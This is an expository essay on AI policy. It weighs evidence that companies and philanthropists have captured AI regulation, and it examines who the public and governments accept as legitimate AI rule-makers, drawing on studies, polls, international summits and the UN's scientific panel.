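Political scientists who study regulatory capture want more evidence of it than a phrase requested by a company appearing in the next draft of a rule, though critics tend to call that capture.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that writers diagnose capture far too easily. They compare it to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on it. To establish capture, an investigator should:

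- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the interest of an industry or another special group
- show that the group intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

A rule that merely suits an industry does not meet this test, and even a frank document may not. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads, because the new commission would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it records only Olney's prediction.

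The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that investigators could equate it with the purpose of a statute that elected politicians passed and courts upheld. Capture would then mean that an industry had pulled an agency away from what the legislature intended. This definition leaves out cases in which companies influenced the statute itself, and it is of little use for US federal policy on frontier AI, because Congress has passed no such statute.

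The EU's code of practice is a better test case for regulatory capture because the EU has a statute, the AI Act, to compare it with. The drafters dropped discrimination from the code's main list of risks, which departed from the Act's preamble and matched what Google and Microsoft had asked for. The weakest part of the case for capture is the claim that the companies caused the change, since the AI Office already had its own doubts about the list.

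Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the rule than with no rule, and strong if the public would be better served by abolishing or completely replacing the rule. If industry lobbying caused the removal of compulsory audits from California's SB 53, and the removal was against the public interest, that would be weak capture, because the public would still have gained published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection.

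The distinction matters because opponents of regulation often move straight from alleging capture to demanding abolition. Ball cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator. He adds that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies might use such a regulator to protect themselves from competition from AI. He proposes licensed private verifiers rather than abolition, but these could also be captured, since developers would choose and pay them.

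Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will make them miss some real cases. Companies seldom write down that they want to defeat the public interest, so a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that none occurred.

### What policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think tank researchers, mostly American. Nobody the team approached worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

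| Route of influence | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that lack computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
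| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | A large number of industry comments on a NIST framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, although in popular accounts of capture, large companies ask for heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals. One of the three thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

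The counts measure how many interviews discussed a route, not whether it changed a law. Showing interviewees a list may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random. The interviews also predate the state frontier laws and the large campaign committees, so donations would probably rank higher today. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Without more agreement on the public interest, experts could disagree about whether a law is sensible or a result of capture.

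### What companies put in writing

Companies may also gain influence by giving officials more technical material than anyone else can respond to. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture". American rule-making is a good place to look for it, because federal agencies usually have to invite written comments on proposed rules, and they publish most of what they receive.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the files an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets came from ten agencies, were strongly related to AI and had each led to some government response. The researchers discarded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, then removed copies from mass campaigns and files they could not process, which left 2,664.

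A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. In a check against hand-marked documents, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, and at least 80% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers used a negative binomial regression, a common model for counts, to estimate how the number of citations varied with the type of commenter. They adjusted for comment length and for organisations and dockets that appeared more than once.

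In this model, a business comment of typical length cites about 4.0 sources. Multiplying 4.0 by another group's ratio gives the expected number of sources in a comment of the same length from that group.

| Commenter | Ratio to business | Expected sources |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
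| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups are too uncertain to rank them. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did, which suggests that companies describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

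Tran and colleagues also found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in an earlier public health study. The 38 commenters who produced 55% of all self-citations were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and again there was no reliable difference between types of commenter after controlling for length and organisation.

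Companies' comments cite less research than other people's, which weakens the argument that companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with research. But a citation count misses some of the research companies provide. A company can supply unpublished test results without citing anything, and the study excluded research reports that commenters attached. The "websites" may also include companies' own technical reports.

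Adjusting for length also removes part of the effect that Wagner described, because volume is one way to overwhelm an official. By the model's estimate, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business comment of twice the typical length would cite about as many sources as a university comment of typical length.

Tran and colleagues interpret the high counts for civil society groups as a sign that these groups are "honest brokers" who widen the choices open to officials. The data cannot establish this, because a campaign group can cite nine sources that all support its own proposal. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed or what effect the citations had.

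Earlier research on other subjects has not settled how much comments affect final rules. Several studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A more recent study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Lobbying, hearings and expertise

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a company's public comments are a poor guide to what its lobbyists request.

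Congressional committees choose who testifies at their public hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This is good evidence that the industry had access but weaker evidence of capture, since the hearings did not produce a federal frontier AI law, an outcome that some companies may have wanted and others not.

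Legislators often invite companies in because they need to learn from them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may depend on dominant companies for the expertise they need. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared arguing with them there to disputing the armed forces' statistics when only the armed forces can produce them.

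The design of a law can make regulators more dependent on developers. A law can have the regulator write specific safety rules, or it can have the developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, for the regulator to accept or reject. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases suit developers' greater knowledge, but that regulators who no longer have to work out adequate practices may build less expertise of their own. They would then find it harder to spot a bad argument. Specific rules avoid this problem only if the regulator knows enough to write good ones.

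### People who change employers

Governments can gain expertise by hiring people from AI companies, which can in turn gain political knowledge by hiring officials. Wei and colleagues give two examples of people moving from government to companies. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising technology companies, co-founded the developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The final Act still placed duties on general-purpose models, so his connections did not guarantee the result.

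People have also moved from companies into government and evaluation, including Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, who both worked at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. A former employee may be lenient with old colleagues, or may know where to look for problems. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, did not stay at CAISI long enough to show either effect.

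Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote for industry-friendly decisions and joined a regulated company a little over a year later. They treat this as a plausible but unproven case of capture. Better evidence would show an official's decisions changing as a job offer approached, compared with the decisions of colleagues who had no such prospect. The interviewees disagreed about whether the revolving door already mattered for AI. Several expected it to matter more once regulators had rules to enforce, and the people who write the first rules will know best how to comply with them.

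Banning such moves would make it harder for regulators to recruit specialists. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, points out that higher private salaries already make this difficult. Temporary placements can build expertise, but they raise the same suspicions. Governments could instead limit the jobs officials may take after leaving government, and enforce those limits properly. One interviewee said that ethics offices reviewed AI and technology jobs less rigorously than jobs in older industries because they did not understand what the roles involved.

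### Philanthropists under the same standard

Wei and colleagues report that companies have also helped fund government positions for technically trained staff, some of them in Congress. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that more technical knowledge in an office made extreme regulation somewhat less likely. This may lead to better laws as well as benefit the companies.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, does something similar with philanthropic money, placing fellows with knowledge of technology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was an important early funder. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

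In October 2023 Politico reported that this network was steering Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, an opinion piece in The National Interest, repeats the charge and blames the network for new policies, including the AI safety institutes. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that they were separate organisations. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that its funders do not select fellows or direct their work.

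This reply addresses direct control but not selection. A foundation that worries about catastrophic risk can fund people who already share its concern, and they will need no instructions. Carpenter and Moss say that groups other than industry can capture policy, for example activists who value safety more than the public does, so a philanthropist's lack of a commercial motive does not rule out capture.

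Intent is easier to show here than in most accusations against companies, since Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted governments to take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Policy also moved in that direction, with the government testing institutes and the state frontier laws. But national security officials, who had their own reasons to worry about biological weapons, wanted this too.

The shift also may not have gone against the public interest. Preventing a mass-casualty attack benefits nearly everyone, so critics would have to show that the shift drew attention away from something more valuable. Their best argument is that officials have limited time and that people who suffer discrimination from AI have fewer advocates in Washington. Comparing bills from congressional offices before and after a fellow arrived, and with those from similar offices without one, would give better evidence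 of influence than a list of who funded whom.

Other foundations have funded different priorities. In November 2023, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, committed more than $200 million to AI work on issues such as democracy, rights and the treatment of workers. In October 2025, a coalition led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network promised $500 million over five years. These sums make it hard to argue that people who warn of catastrophic risk prevailed simply because nobody funded the alternatives, although the 2025 pledge came too late to affect decisions made in 2023.

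Defenders of the safety groups say that critics are focusing on those groups when technology companies have more influence. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reported that Meta had about thirty lobbyists and that IBM had around ten working full-time on AI. The fellowships look small by comparison, but one adviser inside a senator's office may have more influence than several lobbyists outside it.

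The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that advocacy groups can persuade lawmakers that a technology is dangerous, and that established companies can then shape the resulting rules to hurt competitors. Economists call this pattern "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. The theory fits California's frontier AI legislation poorly, since large companies fought SB 1047 and the main duties of its successor fall on large developers. It could fit better if a future law required every developer to get a costly licence.

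### Safety claims as a way to avoid oversight

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies use safety to escape regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that a company can reduce the burden of a law in two ways. It can arrange its conduct so that the law does not apply or nobody can detect a violation, which Wu called avoidance, or it can get the law changed, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology can help with both.

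Their example of avoidance is federated learning, which trains a model partly on users' own devices so that the company does not have to collect the raw data. This can protect privacy, but a company can also cite it as a reason why officials cannot inspect the data. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that such techniques would make it difficult to meet the draft AI Act's requirements for datasets or to give regulators direct access to the data.

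Safety evaluations are their main example of changing the law. Companies call their evaluations rigorous when they present voluntary commitments, but call evaluation an immature science when legislators propose binding rules. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then help develop the science, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and gives companies a reason to ask legislators to wait.

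Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail. Anthropic's tests for biological weapons later gave ambiguous results, which suggests that the point about immaturity was true. It could still be convenient, and legislators could have responded to it by requiring more caution instead of regulating less.

Most of the evidence in the paper is what companies said, which shows what they wanted more clearly than what they got. The best example of a company getting much of what it asked for is the AI Act's treatment of open-source software. Google asked in 2021 for the Act to exclude it, and the final text largely does, except for high-risk systems, banned uses and some systems with transparency duties. But universities and volunteer programmers also benefit from that exemption. Google had less success with its argument about privacy technology, for which the final Act contains no explicit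 exemption.

A tougher test is how companies respond when legislators make voluntary practices compulsory. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that the government willingly followed industry expertise on testing, whereas large parts of the industry fought SB 1047. This fits Yew and Judge's account, but Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and its support, with OpenAI, for audits in Illinois fit less well. Legislators in those states built their laws around the companies' frameworks, so Yew and Judge's account explains the content of American frontier laws better than whether legislators pass them.

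*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that under voluntary commitments, developers define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. Where no public authority has ever set a rule, there is no regulator to capture, so a critic who calls this capture has to show that industry pressure kept the government from acting. A weak company policy doesn't show that by itself, but lobbying against SB 1047 is relevant evidence.

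### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 only after Congress failed to act. He added that the law spared smaller companies, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers.

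The facts support Amodei on start-ups, which are far below the revenue threshold for SB 53's main duties. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role, since campaign groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic endorsed it late. Anthropic's influence has grown since then, partly through campaign spending, so the accusation of regulatory capture, which was weak in 2025, could become stronger.

Sacks had interests of his own as a venture capital investor who advised the White House under waivers from conflict-of-interest rules. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of capture accusations that serve the accuser, and named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. An accuser who stands to benefit can still be right, but to support his accusation, Sacks would have needed to show which rule had moved away from the public interest and how Anthropic had caused it.

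The confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would be stronger evidence of capture than SB 53, because the company clearly meant it to influence Congress. But Congress has not adopted it, so it is at most an attempt at capture. It also fits the kind of capture that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, in which companies obtain weak rules, rather than the heavy regulation that Sacks described.

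The administration later moved towards Anthropic's position on testing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials discussed government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that some of them had mocked. Anthropic could hardly have captured an administration so hostile to it. But the officials also planned to include technology executives in the group that would design the review.

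## Who is accepted as a rule-maker and who is left out

The public might reject a review of AI models designed by officials and technology executives, even if the review is sensible. People who doubt a rule-maker's right to decide are more likely to evade its rules or vote for someone who promises to abolish them. Legitimacy therefore matters even for a body that no industry has captured.

An AI body can earn legitimacy in several ways. The EU's AI Office has a legal mandate, because an elected parliament helped pass the law it enforces. METR relies mainly on its expertise. A regulator that hears objections and gives reasons can win acceptance through fair procedure, even from a company it rules against. The EU's code of practice drew on wide participation. The British institute can point to results, such as the flaws its testers have found in new models. In Suchman's terms, results bring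 pragmatic legitimacy, while the other four mostly bring moral legitimacy.

### A judgement the audience makes

The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that legitimacy is a judgement that a body's audience makes, so good performance does not make a body legitimate. An AI system could behave perfectly and still lack legitimacy if people didn't accept its makers' right to set its goals.

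Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, yet many users asked why a few companies should decide what others could say. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts and gives its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to make them.

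He also separates the forms of law, such as stable published rules, from its substance, which includes public authorship. In survey research he cites from China, legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to respondents, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The danger for AI governance is that people may accept a rule-maker that serves them badly.

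Abiri concludes that law can make acceptance more likely under three conditions:

- Representation is credible. An institution that people already regard as speaking for them, such as a legislature, should adopt the important rules.
- Ordinary people can follow the reasons. The rule-maker might publish a plain-language rulebook and explain each change to it.
- Review can change a decision. Somebody impartial should hear challenges within a fixed time, see the relevant records and be able to correct the result.

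He warns that without these conditions, consultations and appeals become ceremonial. He draws the conditions mainly from research on courts, government agencies and platforms, so applying them to AI evaluators is an extrapolation.

### How CAISI and METR measure up

CAISI, which officials founded, and METR, which began as a team at a nonprofit, test models from several of the same companies. CAISI has the better claim to represent the public because it belongs to a department of an elected government and Congress votes on its funding, though no statute yet defines its job. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so it does badly at explaining its findings publicly, and outsiders have no useful way to challenge them.

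METR has no public mandate, and voters who dislike its priorities cannot remove its directors. It does far better at explaining its reasons. Its reports describe what its staff tested, what access they had and what the companies could remove from the reports. Other researchers can criticise a report in public, but nobody outside METR can make it change a conclusion.

A legal duty to publish would therefore help CAISI, and a public licence would give METR some of the authority it lacks. California's scheme for private verifiers, which the nonprofit Fathom promoted, gives verifiers some public authority because a state agency will choose them under a law that elected legislators passed. But the public will have no state standard for judging the verifiers' work.

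### Whom people say they trust

Polls offer a rough guide to which rule-makers Americans would accept, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults conducted in March, found that 74% thought the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", including 59% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats.

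Respondents were also asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% said they did not know enough. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no, so learning more might not reassure those who said they did not know enough. Neither question covered who should write the rules instead.

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) surveyed 2,036 people in August and September 2025 about how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails".

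| Group | Trust a lot or some |
|---|---|
| Independent experts, including those from public interest groups | 56% |
| Independent organisations | 54% |
| Nonprofits | 51% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% |
| State government agencies | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% |
| Elected officials in Washington (a separate question) | 35% |

Fathom sponsored this survey while promoting independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it had an interest in independent experts ranking first. Its summary says Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry", but the lead over industry is only six points. The survey's wording may account for some of that lead, because it links the experts with the public interest. The summary also says that 35% trust the federal government, but that figure is for elected officials. Federal agencies, which would do most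 of the regulating, scored 42%.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO model and 17% a negative one. Few respondents can have heard of IVOs before, so the result probably depends on how Fathom described them. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no corporate donations. This makes a commercial motive less likely, but an organisation's attachment to its own idea can influence it just as much.

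Researchers at RAND got a different result by making people choose. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", followed by multinational and public-private partnerships. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they distrusted everyone on the list. The question also covered only running AI systems, and a person might want a company to run them and a government to inspect them.

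Gallup found that 97% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and security. Slightly over half thought the government should write them, and about as many thought companies should agree on shared rules. Americans therefore agree much more on wanting rules than on who should write them. Support for international cooperation is also fragile, falling from 47% to 34% if the United States had to give up some control, according to an early 2026 Fathom survey reported in Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

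People in other countries also have reservations about American control. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* puts the median for people's own governments at 55%, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so many people use AI from countries they do not trust to regulate it.

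### How each host changed the summits

The governments of those users have had to wait for invitations to the main international meetings on AI. The summit series that began at Bletchley Park has no secretariat or charter, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Each host can therefore largely decide who attends and what they discuss.

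| Summit | Name | Participants | Place of civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | About 100 | Limited |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 1,000 | Working groups, but restricted entry to the main event |
| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 600,000 recorded | Sessions in the official programme, but no entry on the day of the prime minister's speech |

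Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* describes how Britain brought together politicians and the chief executives of frontier AI companies to discuss extreme risks. The United States, China and other countries signed a declaration acknowledging concerns about losing control of AI. The 2024 Seoul summit kept this focus, and the companies promised there to publish safety frameworks.

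According to the Atlantic Council, France invited 90 countries to the Paris summit, partly in response to complaints that poorer countries had played only a symbolic part at Bletchley. France also launched Current AI, a $400 million project for public interest AI with backers in countries such as Kenya, Chile and India. But in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) see a shift in the agenda at both Paris and Delhi, away from safety and governance and towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies.

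India was the first host from the "global majority", a term its supporters use for the mostly poorer countries where most people live. It opened the event to the public and put national control of AI and access to computing on the agenda. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration. Hickok and colleagues welcomed these themes but objected that the declaration neglected human rights and created no way to check whether signatories kept their voluntary promises.

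Attendance at the Delhi summit was a poor measure of influence. The organisers excluded civil society groups on the day heads of state and senior executives gathered to hear Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Hickok and her co-authors work for organisations that want a larger role at these meetings, so they are not neutral, but Alanoca and Okolo describe the same exclusion.

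The hosts, who had AI industries to promote, chose the new agendas, which focused less on safety. The wider guest list can't explain much of this shift, because the campaigners and researchers who attended had little say in the decisions.

### The United Nations tries universal membership

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to publish yearly assessments of research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

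The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2 for the appointments in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Different governments judged the panel by different standards:

- The United States disputed its mandate and called it a "significant overreach".
- Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, stressed their fair inclusion in governing AI.
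- The EU and Britain said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence and scientific quality. Britain also asked the members to publish their procedures for handling disagreement.
- Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank.

These reactions support Abiri's view that legitimacy depends on the audience. Most governments saw the panel's 40 members as properly chosen, but the government of the country with the most frontier AI companies saw them as unauthorised. The panel has no power to regulate, which probably made it easier for so many governments to accept.

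The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, just before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. UN secretary-general António Guterres said the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table", the UN's telecommunications agency reported (ITU, 2026). The United States stayed away. Delegations came from 163 countries, along with more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

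El Salvador and Estonia chaired the UN Global Dialogue and consulted widely beforehand. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant. Aneja and Gupta praise the openness but find it unclear how the chairs would use the suggestions. They add that the Dialogue cannot enforce anything and largely avoided military AI and domestic surveillance. By Abiri's conditions, it represents governments well but offers no review, because it makes no binding decisions to challenge.

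### People without a seat

Governments hold the seats at the UN, so even universal membership leaves out many of the people AI affects. According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, nongovernmental organisations needed accreditation to attend the Dialogue, and individuals could not attend in a personal capacity. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They asked for help with visas, more regional and online consultations, and effective participation for groups that represent workers and other marginalised people.

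Some excluded groups have organised their own meetings. Alongside the Delhi summit, Hickok's organisation and an Indian university centre brought together more than 400 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of AI companies, asked whether summits distract from national and local campaigns, such as those over data centers. Quinnipiac University found that 65% of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their community and 24% would support one. Residents have more influence over such a project than over a summit declaration, because a company usually needs local permits to build.

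Labour unions can bargain directly with employers. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and obtained a contract that limits how Hollywood studios may use AI in scriptwriting. Such a contract can bind employers without a new law, but it protects only the workers it covers. Unions also lobby, as the AFL-CIO did against the draft federal law that would have overridden state AI rules. Civil rights and civil liberties groups have usually had to comment on texts that others drafted, as with the EU's code, but the Center for Democracy and Technology has joined the evaluators' association, which gives it a place among those who write testing standards.

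Countries without frontier companies have fewer ways to bargain. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* points out that a handful of countries develop and evaluate most influential models, while other societies use them with little say over the standards. This can make evaluations worse as well as less fair, since a test written in one country may miss how a model behaves in another language or setting. The article recommends regional networks that develop their own expertise, and cites the Smart Africa AI Council as a start. A network could pool scarce specialists, but it would still need developers or foreign institutes to give it access to unreleased models.

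### A constitution from the public

Anthropic tried a more direct form of participation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public input into technology. They asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI chatbot should follow, choosing participants to reflect the population's age, gender, income and geography. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements.

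The organisers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions and left out divisive ones. They then edited the remaining statements into a constitution, a written set of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. This constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, but put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

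Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but added a principle about disability rights from the public exercise when it trained Claude 3.

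The sample gave the exercise a better claim to represent Americans than a committee of employees would have, although Claude also has users in many other countries. Anthropic chose the question, helped to edit the answers and decided which to adopt, and participants could not appeal. Abiri wants public bodies to adopt such constitutions and to be required to respond to participants' proposals and justify any departure from them. That would give participants more power, but a government that wrote a chatbot's principles could also use them to suppress criticism.

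### Does participation cost speed and expertise?

The exercises so far give little support to the claim that wide participation must be slow. The EU's chairs finished their code within a year, while committees staffed largely by industry experts fell behind on technical standards. The UN panel produced its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment. The chairs saved time because they did not need a consensus, and the panel saved time because it summarised existing research instead of negotiating rules. Even so, companies and officials often have to act before they can consult everyone, and most people cannot judge whether a monitoring system will catch a deceptive agent.

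Participation takes more money and time from participants than from organisers. Small groups must pay for travel to expensive cities and read long drafts at short notice, while a large company can assign several employees to the work. Fast processes therefore tend to favour organisations that already have staff, as some participants in the EU's code process complained. Paying for travel and publishing drafts earlier would reduce this advantage, though earlier publication would lengthen the schedule.

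How much expertise is lost when non-specialists help make rules depends on the question. Anthropic's participants did not need to know how to train a model to say how it should treat people, and engineers did the technical work afterwards. The same division of work could apply to catastrophic risk. Specialists would estimate the chance that a model helps someone cause an epidemic, and a citizens' panel or a legislature would decide how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. That threshold could be set in advance, so that officials would not need to consult the public when an evaluator gave them 72 hours' warning of a dangerous model.
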